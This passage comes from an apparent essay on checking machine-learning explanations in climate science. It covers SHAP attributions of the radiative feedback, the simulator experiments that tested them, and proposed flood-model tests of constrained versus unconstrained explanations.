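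Those direct experiments were a better test of the fine scales. In each, researchers warm one patch of ocean in the climate model and compare the radiation with an unchanged run. The patches are tens of degrees across, so the resulting map is smooth. When the researchers gave the trained network the same warm patches, its map also lost most of its fine detail and looked much more like the climate model's.

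They then ran the climate model with smaller patches in the equatorial Pacific, which revealed some finer structure in the model. Part of the expected smoothness had therefore come from the size of the patches. The two maps were not identical, and both were smoother than the network's cell-by-cell gradient. The experiment did not reach the scale of single grid cells, so the finest detail could still be an artefact.

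Van Loon and colleagues used a simulator to test a SHAP attribution. They estimated that the feedback $\lambda$ weakened from about −3 in 1981–2010 to about −2 in 1996–2025, and SHAP attributed about 30% of the change to the subtropical Northeast Pacific. They then ran the climate model E3SMv2 five times with sea temperatures in that region fixed at their 1979 values. By 1993–2022, the feedback was stronger in these runs than in the ordinary ones, mainly because of how clouds affected sunlight. We would expect this if warming in the region had weakened the feedback by reducing low cloud.

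This result supports the SHAP map because the simulation could have contradicted it, but it does not validate the rest of the map. Van Loon and colleagues caution that the network may attribute a change in radiation to the place where it occurs instead of the distant place that caused it.

The Northeast Pacific result also agreed with earlier research. The network attributed most of the feedback's overall size to land, a less expected result that has not had the same test. Van Loon and colleagues suspect this may reflect the stronger warming there, so they used the network only to explain changes over time. But *Quantifying the radiative response to surface temperature variability* cites an analysis of recent observations by Thompson and colleagues that attributed about 70% of the negative feedback to land. Both results are statistical, so land could be a proxy in each. Van Loon and colleagues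 propose comparing the network with simulations that hold land temperatures fixed.

Testing under new conditions provides another check, but the result depends on the training data. In the comparison of methods, the network greatly underestimated the response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, although the original network, trained on about ten times as much data, had predicted such responses well. A single $\lambda$ estimated from natural variability came closer than any of the pattern-based methods, but this does not hold for every climate model.

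Real observations will take longer to help. Reliable satellite measurements of the energy imbalance began in 2001, and they do not separate the Earth's response from outside influences. One estimate is that it will take around 50 years of continuous data to constrain the response to climate change using natural variability.

### Tests that both sides could accept

Researchers could test whether physically constrained explanations help or mislead people by building flood models with known behavior. Some models would wrongly predict lower flood risk when more rain falls in ordinary storms, and others would make errors only on physically impossible inputs. A third group would have learned a surprising but correct relation, such as lower flood risk on rainy days in a mountain basin where floods come from snow melting in clear, warm weather. Hydrologists would receive either constrained or unconstrained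 explanations, predict how each model would respond to new, realistic weather, and decide whether to trust it.

Supporters of constrained explanations should change their minds if hydrologists who use them miss more of the backward models or reject more of the surprising but correct ones. If unconstrained explanations cause more false alarms about models that fail only on impossible inputs, without catching more real faults, their supporters should concede.

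Both sides could accept a stricter version of the Northeast Pacific experiment as a test of a claimed discovery. Before running the simulator, the researchers would state which region matters and the sign and approximate size of its effect. They would then hold that region's temperature fixed in several climate models that had not supplied training data. For comparison, they would do the same for a region of similar size marked as unimportant in the explanation.
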